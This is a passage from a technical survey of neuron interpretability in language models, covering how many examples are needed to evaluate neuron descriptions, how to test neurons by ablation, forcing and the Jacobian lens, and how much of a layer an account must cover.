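### Counting only the relevant examples

Two descriptions that each fit one passage in a thousand can differ in accuracy by at most 0.002, so a comparison with a margin of 0.05 cannot distinguish them. Precision, recall and IoU are more informative, but each is calculated from only some of the passages.

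A description's precision is the share of passages fitting it on which the neuron fires. Discarding the passages that don't fit leaves a random sample of those that do, so the same formula applies, with $n$ as the number of fitting passages. For recall, $n$ is the number of passages on which the neuron fires. For IoU, $n$ is the number of passages where the neuron fires or the description fits, or both.

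Yan and colleagues give these formulas with the names "precision" and "recall" swapped. They treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so their "recall" is the description's precision. Their summary table also defines the relevant passages as a share of the dataset, which would make the margins far too large. Their appendix correctly uses a count.

Measuring the precision of 1,000 candidates to within 0.05 still takes about 2,119 relevant passages for each candidate. If a concept occurs in one passage in a thousand, finding that many takes about 2.1 million random passages. A random sample of only 2,119 would contain the concept about twice, and the margin for precision would be larger than 1, too wide to rule out any value.

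AUROC has a similar problem. It is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random input with the concept than on a random one without it. If a share $\rho$ of inputs contains the concept, the formula for AUROC has $\rho(1-\rho)n$ in place of $n$, so a concept found in one in a thousand inputs again needs about 2.1 million inputs.

Nobody has to read all of these passages. To measure recall, a computer can record activations on millions of passages and randomly sample those on which the neuron fires, and people or a language model then judge only the sample. Precision is harder to measure because someone has to find passages that fit the description. A language model can write them, but the result then applies to model-written passages and may not hold for ordinary text.

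Such tests can reveal serious errors. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 in an automated test, but which did not respond to any of the texts generated to activate them. For three of the eight, the way the generated texts began may have caused the failure. Each feature was tested on only ten generated texts, and no activations in ten is compatible with a true activation rate of up to 26 percent.

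Importance sampling also reduces the number of labels needed. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to estimate the correlation between a concept and a neuron's activation. They mostly showed people images on which the neuron fired strongly and an inexpensive model detected the concept. To correct for this choice, they weighted the images so that, for example, an image 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counted one twentieth as much.

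Importance sampling reached the same error as random sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Together with a better way of combining people's answers, it cut the estimated cost of judging 1,000 descriptions from \$108,000 to \$720. With 90 images per description and two people per image, the expected error in the estimated correlation was 12 to 16 percent of its value. Researchers still have to record activations on enough inputs to include the rare cases.

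### Many neurons cost less than rare concepts

Suppose a researcher wants the guarantee to hold for all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B at once. The number of comparisons rises from 1,000 to about 14.3 million, and the requirement becomes

$$n=\frac{\ln(40{,}000\times 14{,}336)}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 4{,}033.$$

So covering the whole layer takes less than twice as many passages as covering one neuron. Doubling the number of neurons adds only 139 passages, because the formula depends on the logarithm of that number. If a concept is half as common, measuring its precision takes twice as many random passages.

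This is consistent with the rank argument, which is about dividing one property among many neurons at once. Here, the researcher tests each neuron separately, so they can reuse the same passages for every neuron. A sample of 4,033 passages can therefore be enough to estimate how accurate a description is for every neuron in the layer, without being enough to determine which neurons a probe for French should use.

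### Simulations and a test with images

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. They used two setups, and the neuron fired on 5 percent of inputs in both. In the first, the concept was also present in 5 percent of inputs, and 3 percent of inputs had both the concept and a firing neuron. In the second, the concept was present in only 0.1 percent of inputs, and the neuron fired on 90 percent of those. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the margin of error that 95 percent of the estimates fell within.

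Accuracy had the smallest error in both setups, but this is no reason to prefer it. In the second setup, the concept's accuracy is 0.951, and a description that fits nothing would score 0.950.

With the rare concept, the errors for AUROC and the description's precision were much larger than those for recall and IoU, partly because recall and IoU have much smaller values. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, about 10 contain the concept and about 500 make the neuron fire. Precision is 0.9 with a typical error of about 0.095, and recall is 0.018 with a typical error of about 0.006. Relative to the true value, the error is larger for recall, at about a third compared with about a tenth for precision.

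In another simulation, Yan and colleagues chose the apparent best of 1,000 concepts, with frequencies between 0.01 and 10 percent, and measured how far it fell short of the actual best. Using four times as many examples roughly halved the shortfall, as the theory predicts. They have no formula for correlation, but its error shrank at about the same rate on artificial data.

Yan and colleagues also tried different sample sizes on a real network, ResNet-50. They named its neurons using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text. One neuron's name varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's among "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture". They judged that the names became more accurate with more images. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since it comes from a few examples judged by eye.

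### How stable the names are

A researcher may also want to know whether another sample would have produced the same name. Yan and colleagues estimate this with the bootstrap. In each of 100 runs, they draw inputs at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, to make a new dataset of the same size, and then name the neuron again. Instead of a single name, they report the most frequent names, adding names until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

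They applied the bootstrap to CLIP-Dissect and to NetDissect, an older method that compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have labeled. The table shows how often the most frequent name came up, and how many names it took to cover 90 percent of the runs. All three networks are vision models, so the figures may not apply to language models.

| Network | Top name, CLIP-Dissect | Top name, NetDissect | Names for 90%, CLIP-Dissect | Names for 90%, NetDissect |
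|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

A method can have low stability and still describe the neuron correctly. If the runs alternate between "python" and "reptiles", the name changes but the meaning changes little. High stability doesn't show that the name is right either, since a method that called every neuron "object" would be perfectly stable.

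The bootstrap can show that a name depends on only a few inputs. If a mode has a single example in the dataset, about 37 percent of resamples will leave it out. But the bootstrap can't reveal a mode that is missing from the dataset, because every resample is drawn from that dataset.

With CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took only about 30 percent longer than one, because the activations have to be recorded only once. Descriptions written by a language model would take more work, because the model would have to write a new one for each run and someone would have to decide which descriptions mean the same thing.

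The closest evidence for language models comes from sparse autoencoder features. Van der Ben and colleagues drew 10 passages from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, had a model write a description from them, and scored it. They did this five times per feature, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. This share was between −0.08 and 0.35 across four scoring methods and two models. A share of 1 would mean that the draw makes no difference, and estimates near or below zero mean that the scores hardly distinguish one feature from another.

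Small test sets are probably part of the reason. The detection test used ten activating and ten other passages per feature. A success rate of 80 percent measured on ten passages has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### The guarantee for a set of names

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the bootstrap set contains the right concept. They assume that this concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by at least $\Delta$. For accuracy, the probability that a single run picks a wrong concept is then at most

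$$p=2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, reducing $p$ to 5 percent takes about 8,477 examples if the lead is 0.05, and about 212,000 if it is 0.01. If the list contains two synonyms, the lead is practically zero and no realistic sample is large enough.

The set can miss the right concept only if at least 95 of the 100 runs picked a wrong one. If the runs were independent, as the proof assumes, 95 errors would practically never happen with $p$ at 5 percent. But all the runs use the same original dataset, so if it happens to favor a wrong concept, most runs will pick that concept.

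A weaker guarantee holds without independence. If each run has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong runs out of 100 is 5, so the probability of 95 or more is at most 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. This bound still requires the 5 percent to hold for resampled datasets, but the formula for $p$ applies to fresh ones. A resample has a larger error because it adds its own random variation to that of the original dataset.

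The theorem's formula also appears in two versions, one in the main text and one in the appendix. With $p$ at 5 percent and 95 runs covered by the set, the first guarantees a probability of about 44 percent and the second a probability near zero. Neither version is the sum that the argument requires. The bootstrap is still useful for finding unstable names, but researchers shouldn't quote the theorem's probability as the chance that the set is right.

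### When the other assumptions fail

The formulas assume independent examples. Language model tests can violate this assumption because several questions often concern the same text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports a reading test whose standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for such groups. Making up for the lost precision would take about nine times as many questions. If passages in a neuron study were related as closely, the 2,119 examples needed would become about 19,700.

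The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. To correct for this, the paper resamples whole groups of related questions. A bootstrap of neuron descriptions would likewise draw whole documents instead of single passages.

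Examples must also come from the kind of input the claim is about. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to detect lung opacity but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. More data from the same source will not reveal the mistake, as with the cooking neuron and the French recipes.

The limit on errors in the scores holds even if the right concept isn't on the list, but it guarantees only that the winner is close to the best concept available. If a neuron fires on US college towns and the list has only "city" and "university", more passages will only show which of the two matches better. If a language model writes the descriptions instead, there is no fixed list. The simplest approach is then to test its candidates on fresh passages and count only those candidates in the formula. For 25 candidates, as in the project by Choi and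 colleagues, the formula gives about 1,380 relevant passages.

Label errors are harder to deal with because more data does not remove them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that people recruited online were wrong about 13 percent of the time when judging whether an image contained a concept. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 100,000 images. At this error rate, a single person would correctly mark 87 of the 100 images that contain the concept and wrongly mark about 12,990 others. Precision calculated from these labels would mostly reflect images without the concept.

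They solve this by combining the answers using Bayes' rule, which also accounts for how common the concept is. If 1 percent of images contain the concept and two people independently report seeing it, the probability that it is there is only 31 percent. If three people independently report it, the probability is 75 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues got better results by replacing the fixed 1 percent with an image model's estimate for each image. Language models that judge whether a passage fits a description also make mistakes, so researchers should measure the models' error rate on passages with known answers.

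A large sample also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Chen trained a small model to predict the activations of sparse autoencoder features on a website's stored excerpts. Without any descriptions, the model reached 83 percent of the score it achieved with them. More excerpts of this kind would make the score more precise, but the descriptions would still account for only a small part of it.

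### Comparing two descriptions

It takes fewer passages to find out which of two descriptions is better than to measure each one exactly, provided both face the same passages. Passages that are hard for one description tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels out when one subtracts the scores. Miller gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, which also works for descriptions:

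$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference in score on a single passage. The two constants set the false-positive rate to 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real difference to 80 percent. In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Giving each model separate questions would take about 1,450 per model.

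For neurons, it's even better to look only at passages where the descriptions disagree. To choose between "US college towns" and "any town", for example, one needs passages that mention towns without a college. About 30 such passages are enough for the same error rates if the better description is right in 75 percent of them, and about 85 if it is right in 65 percent.

### Sample sizes by question

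Finding the neurons that together produce a behavior can take far more data, unless only a few matter. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They found these neurons by using gradients to calculate how much each one affected the output, so they didn't have to fit thousands of unknown weights to labeled texts. A researcher who uses only labels and recorded activations needs the amount of data shown in the last row below.

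The table assumes independent examples and correct labels. The margins of error are 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and "rare" means one passage in a thousand.

| Question | Examples needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Does a neuron have a mode that occurs on one token in a million? | 3 million tokens to see it once, 15.7 million to see it ten times | The mode is that common in the corpus |
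| What is the precision of one description? | About 385 passages that fit it, or 385,000 random passages if it is rare | The passages played no part in writing the description |
| What is its recall? | About 385 passages on which the neuron fires | They are a random sample of all firings, not the strongest ones |
| What is the precision of each of 1,000 candidates? | About 2,119 fitting passages per candidate, or 2.1 million random passages if they are rare | The list of candidates is fixed in advance |
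| The same, for all 14,336 neurons in a layer | About 4,033 fitting passages per candidate, or 4 million random passages if they are rare | The same passages can serve for every neuron |
| Which of two descriptions is better? | About 30 to 85 passages on which they disagree | The better one is right in 65 to 75 percent of the disagreements |
| Which neurons in a layer of 14,336 jointly carry a behavior? | At least 14,336 texts if any neuron may matter; about 500, times a constant, if only 100 do | The neurons' activations are not too strongly correlated, and an intervention confirms the result |

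## Testing by intervention what a neuron does

Using more passages makes a description of when a neuron fires more accurate, but it doesn't show how the firing affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts on which it fires. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe another feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition and makes the model write about war when amplified. Its inputs alone would suggest a business feature, but its inputs and outputs together suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

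Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions for each of 100 autoencoder features, one based on the passages that activate the feature and one on the tokens it promotes. The descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For the rest, one description completed or generalized the other.

A researcher can study what a neuron does by reading its output vector, switching the neuron off, forcing its activation to another value, or following its effect through later layers. Reading the output vector takes the least computation and usually comes first.

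### Reading the output vector

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding, as described earlier, gives one list of tokens that the neuron promotes and another that it suppresses. For the negative pole, the neuron suppresses the tokens in the first list and promotes those in the second.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how informative these lists are for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each neuron from its top and bottom tokens, and another wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The sentences meant to activate the neuron had the higher average activation for 71 percent of the neurons, compared with 86 percent when the description came from activating passages. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so a neuron's output gives some information about its inputs.

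A neuron whose top tokens have nothing in common may still have a function. Some neurons, for example, track position or adjust the model's confidence. The neuron's output may also become meaningful only after later layers process it, and comparing it directly with the unembedding leaves those layers out.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes later layers into account. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ alters the residual stream after the last layer:

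$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$. The average is over 1,000 prompts, all tokens $t$ in them, and each position $t'$ from $t$ onward, so it includes effects on words the model produces later. For a neuron, one multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding.

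Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". A neuron with output vector (1, 0) seems to promote only "cat". But if later layers, on average, add twice the first entry to the second, (1, 0) becomes (1, 2) by the last layer, and the neuron promotes "dog" more than "cat".

The average matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt required. But if a neuron promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the average is zero and hides both effects.

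The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to a minority of token positions that distort the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and learns how to weight the matrices, which mostly means discarding the bad ones.

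### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reexamine three common objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They read what each neuron contributes to the output and tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

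They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Their main example is the "John" neuron described earlier, which adds that name for both a password cracker and the author of a Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. A researcher who read the vector without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

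This result is compatible with the reports of neurons that fire on unrelated inputs, because the same word can come next in very different texts. But although its output is consistent, the "John" neuron isn't a good detector of texts about password cracking, since it also fires on the Gospel.

The 1 percent figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons. At that rate, if 1,000 neurons contribute noticeably at one token, ten of them could be adding two concepts. The figure excludes a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, because it never adds both at once. The lens may also miss a second concept that has no single-token name, and the figure depends on someone's judgment of which concepts are related.

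Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This seems to conflict with the reason for using the J-lens, that representations change between layers. They could both be true if the middle layers share one set of directions and the last layers convert these into scores for the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a change of this kind, from abstract concepts to the word the model is about to produce.

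### Switching a neuron off

A neuron's output vector shows what the neuron could contribute. Ablating the neuron tests whether that contribution affects the model's output, usually by measuring the change in the prediction loss or in the score of a particular answer.

An intervention on a neuron must be tested on text where the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the average loss on random text rises by only 0.00005, which would make the neuron look useless.

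The replacement value also matters. Common choices are zero, the neuron's average activation, and its activation on some other text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these can be very different interventions. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the claimed fact, and asked whether each statement was true. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

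$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At 0, its activation no longer differs between true and false, and at −1 the neuron has its partner's activation.

Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing it with zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.67, which is more than a full swap. On the false statement, the same replacement gives +1.67, which exaggerates the neuron's normal response. Only a value of 2.5 removes the difference. An average activation generally comes closer to this value than zero does, but the dose can still be far off when the two activations are nearly equal. For activations of 2.6 and 2.4, an average of 2 gives a dose of −5. Zero is still a reasonable choice for testing what the neuron's entire output does, but not for testing how the neuron helps tell true from false.

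In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that mattered far more than the others they tested. Swapping these neurons' activations between partners reduced the difference in scores between true and false statements by 53 to 57 percent. A swap reverses the neurons' contribution instead of removing it, so if they accounted for the whole verdict, a swap would reverse the difference, which is a drop of 200 percent. Assuming that effects add up, the neurons account for 26 to 28 percent of the verdict. That is a lot for one or two neurons, but Ahmad and colleagues conclude that they account for more than half.

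When ablating a neuron changes nothing, the simplest explanation is that the model didn't need it on that text. But the replacement value may have been close to the neuron's normal activation, other neurons may have been enough without it, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

### Forcing a neuron up or down

Forcing means setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value, often on texts where the neuron would normally be inactive. The researcher raises or lowers this value and measures how the model's output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this on 32 random passages per neuron and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

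In another test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the comparison between neurons fairer by adjusting the forced values until each one changed the model's next-word predictions by a set amount. A language model then read three sets of generated texts, one from the neuron or feature being described and two from others, and picked the set it thought matched the description best. Descriptions based on output tokens generally did better than those based on activating passages. In MLP layers, however, even the best results were only 45 to 50 percent correct, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

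If forcing a neuron's activation to a chosen value has no effect, the change may have been too small, or the text may have contained nothing for the neuron's output to act on. For example, a neuron that makes "war" more likely after "trade" may do little in a recipe. The best evidence comes from setting the activation to values the neuron reaches in ordinary text, in places where a similar activation would be plausible.

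Forcing a neuron's activation can be useful even without a full account of the neuron's role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

### Following the effect through later layers

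Ablation and forcing show how much the model's output changes but not how the neuron causes the change. A neuron can affect the model's output directly, because its output vector stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, or indirectly, because that vector changes what later attention and MLP blocks compute.

The first step of an indirect effect is easy to calculate. Ignoring the rescaling step, a neuron with activation $a_j$ changes the weighted sum of a later neuron $k$ by

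$$a_j\,(w_{\text{in}}^{k}\cdot w_{\text{out}}^{j}).$$

If $a_j$ is 5 and the two vectors have a dot product of 0.2, the later neuron's sum rises by 1. With ReLU, a sum that would otherwise be 0.5 becomes 1.5, which triples the neuron's activation, but if the sum would otherwise be −3, the neuron stays inactive. The same connection can therefore affect the later neuron on one text and not on another, so finding no effect on a few texts doesn't rule out the connection.

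A researcher can separate the two kinds of effect by ablating the neuron while holding all later blocks at the values they had in the normal run. The resulting change in the output is the direct effect. Letting the later blocks respond gives the total effect, and the difference between the two effects is the later blocks' contribution. To measure a single path, the researcher can let only one later neuron respond. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace many such paths at once. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by the neurons before and after it.

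### Compensation by later layers

The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, and that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely next token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

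Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on a wide range of text. The rest of the model often compensated for the missing head, but only partly, and the amount varied from head to head. They found two partial causes, which are the final rescaling step, which can enlarge what remains when a component is gone, and a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write.

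Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons don't react to an ablation. In their account, some later neurons always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of that, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the later neuron's −1, so the score falls by 3 rather than 4. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, though it looks as if it had replaced part of the loss. If it had subtracted all 4, the ablation would not have changed the score.

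To test this, they weakened the signal of the main true/false neurons in steps and measured each later unit's contribution $E_r$ to the verdict at every dose. If a unit were a backup that switches on, its contribution would stay flat and then rise suddenly. If it were a standing counterweight, its contribution would follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The number $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes independently of the main neurons, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means the unit opposes their effect. Of the 81 units tested, which included MLP neurons and directions in attention heads, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The rescaling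 step accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the changes checked.

The researchers picked all of these units because their output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", but many contributed nothing to the correct verdict or worked against it. One neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", yet it slightly pushes the model away from the correct verdict on both true and false statements. Someone reading only its token list would have expected a different role.

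This is good evidence for counterweights in true/false judgments, but Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of task in these four models and measured only the first word of the answer. They also tested GPT-2 small on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test there followed the straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. Rushing and Nanda studied much more varied text and considered a single mechanism unlikely, so counterweights may explain only part of the compensation they saw.

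### When several neurons each suffice

Ablation can also miss a neuron because another one does the same job. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. The earlier example of two units that each copy the input is a simple case. In a language model, two neurons might each recognize the person a question is about, while a later neuron promotes the answer "unknown" with activation

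$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two neurons' activations. If both are 1, the later neuron is off. If one of them is removed, the sum is 0 and the later neuron is still off. Only removing both turns it on. Two single ablations would suggest that neither neuron matters, although together they determine whether the model admits ignorance.

The usual measure of this is the effect of removing both neurons minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero if the neurons act independently and 1 in this example. Ahmad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models with two main true/false neurons. At low doses, weakening both neurons changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone.

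Some apparent overdetermination disappears when researchers measure the model's scores and not only its answers. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the score for "Paris", and without both of them "London" would lead by 5. Removing one neuron lowers the score for "Paris" by 6, but "Paris" still leads by 1, so the answer stays the same.

Testing all pairs of neurons is feasible for one layer and one text, but barely feasible for more. The table assumes a layer of 14,336 neurons, one text and 100 model runs per second.

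| Neurons removed together | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,336 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | About 103 million | 12 days |
| 3 | About 491 billion | 156 years |

All pairs in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 33 years for one text, because there are about 105 billion of them.

Testing groups of neurons is faster than testing each pair separately. A random tenth of a layer's neurons includes both members of a given pair about 1 percent of the time, so testing about 460 random groups gives a 99 percent chance of removing that pair together at least once. But each group has about 1,434 neurons, and removing so many may damage the model in unrelated ways. One would still have to find the pair within the group.

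Gradients can suggest candidates, but they can miss the same neurons that single ablations miss. In the example above, small changes to $a$ or $b$ leave the later neuron off, so the gradient is zero. Raising both activations together from 0 to 1 and averaging the gradient along the way gives −0.5 for each neuron, so this method finds both.

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show that this is a practical problem. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths. An explanation of one such neuron can therefore be right even if removing the neuron has no visible effect, but it would be wrong to say that the model stores the fact in that neuron.

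### Every neuron on one prompt

Intervening on one neuron at a time is fast enough to cover a whole model if each test uses very few texts. The *Neuron Persona Library* contains two replies from Qwen3-8B to "Who are you?" for each of the model's 442,368 neurons, one with the neuron pushed up and one with it pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

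The site's creators began with pushes 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times that length, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. These sizes don't depend on the neuron's normal range. If the residual stream has a typical length of 100 and the neuron's output vector has a length of 0.5, the first push is equivalent to an activation of 250, even if its activation never exceeds 10 in ordinary text.

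The collection therefore covers every neuron but almost no inputs. If pushing a neuron leaves the reply unchanged, the neuron may still have a large effect when the prompt is a chemistry question or a line of code. Covering 1,000 prompts in the same way would take about 1.9 billion replies, including retries.

Individual entries are also uncertain. According to the site, about a third of replies under strong pushes change when the computer processes the same prompt alongside different ones. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the creators repeated the test with the prompts grouped in three different ways. A language model assigned all the labels, and no person has checked them.

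One could test whether the personas depend on particular neurons by pushing the model equally far in random directions. If about 4 percent of those pushes also produced personas, the total would reflect how Qwen3-8B responds to any strong disturbance. A particular neuron could still matter if it repeatedly produced the same persona at activations it reaches in ordinary text.

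## How many neurons an account of a layer must cover

To explain a whole layer, a researcher needs good explanations of single neurons and needs to know how many neurons to explain. Neuron coverage is the share of a layer that someone has explained, measured either by the number of neurons or by their effect on the output. Suppose ten neurons in a layer of 1,000 produce nearly all of the layer's effect on the output for a certain kind of text. An account of those ten covers 1 percent of the layer by number but nearly 100 percent by effect for that text.

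One way to measure coverage is to switch off every neuron that has no explanation and see how much the model's predictions change. A similar test, switching off the neurons with weak activations, gives a rough idea of how many neurons matter.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

For each token, the router in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chooses experts that together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the actual next token. If the loss started at 2.0, it rose by 0.058, the same increase as when the probability of the right token falls from 0.5 to 0.472.

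A small average rise in loss doesn't show that every ability survived, because the damage could be concentrated on a few tokens. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the right token would become about 330 times less likely.

Weak activations could also add up to a large effect. The test removes 3,776 of them per layer. Suppose each adds a vector one fiftieth as long as a strong neuron's. If these vectors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 1.2 times as long as one strong neuron's vector. If they all point the same way, the sum is 75 times as long. The small rise in loss suggests that the model rarely depends on weak activations adding up, at least on the test texts.

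Reasoning may be an exception. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, which suggests that removing weak activations had damaged it. The name apparently means that a neuron's gate and linear input are both negative. Such activations are usually weak and positive, like the earlier example with a gate value of −1, so a rule based only on strength would discard most of them.

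Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model comes from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Their results on what neurons do, and how well they can be described, are strongest for these extremes. An account of these extremes can therefore cover most of a layer's effect while leaving out most of its activations.

### Few modes, with exceptions

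Tigges and colleagues also counted how many roles each neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drove a firing and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar firings into modes. Firings on passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

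This fits Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, but Cammarata also coauthored the study, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between separate groups. Even if only one in ten of the 320 strongest neurons had several important modes, a researcher would still have to work out which mode was active for 32 neurons in every layer, on every token.

Descriptions of a layer's neurons can cover nearly all of the layer's effect on average and still miss the part that matters in a particular text. The Colorado neuron that also occasionally fires on tornadoes is an example. If tornadoes account for little of its total effect, "Colorado" describes the neuron almost completely. But in a report about a tornado in Kansas, that description doesn't explain why the neuron fires.

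### What the description scores mean for a layer

A judge model given only an AI agent's description of the neuron could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. As with other tests against random text, precision can still be low if the neuron fires rarely.

Errors also accumulate when one uses many descriptions at once. Suppose someone had a description for each of the 4,096 active neurons in a layer and used them to predict which 320 would fire strongly on a token. If each prediction were right 95 percent of the time, they would correctly list 304 of the 320 but also wrongly list 189 others, so more than a third of the list would be wrong. Predictions for single tokens are probably harder than for whole passages, so the real list might be worse.

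The second score tests whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated activations should undo some of the damage from the ablation. If $L$ is the loss, the score is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

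where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after restoring as much as the test allows. Tigges and colleagues report a recovery of 73 percent.

Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss on some texts from 2.00 to 2.10, and that the test can at best bring it back down to 2.02. A recovery of 73 percent then lowers the loss to about 2.042, which undoes 73 percent of the restorable damage but only 58 percent of all the damage. The score is useful because it requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires and gives more weight to errors that raise the loss more.

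But the score comes from replacing only one neuron. Supporting a claim about a layer would require replacing all of its strong activations with predicted ones at once. The errors might partly cancel, or they might add up and push later layers into states they never reach in ordinary use. Scores for single neurons can't show which would happen.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

These results all come from one model, but inneratom-ai repeated the test of strong activations on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to be kept to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

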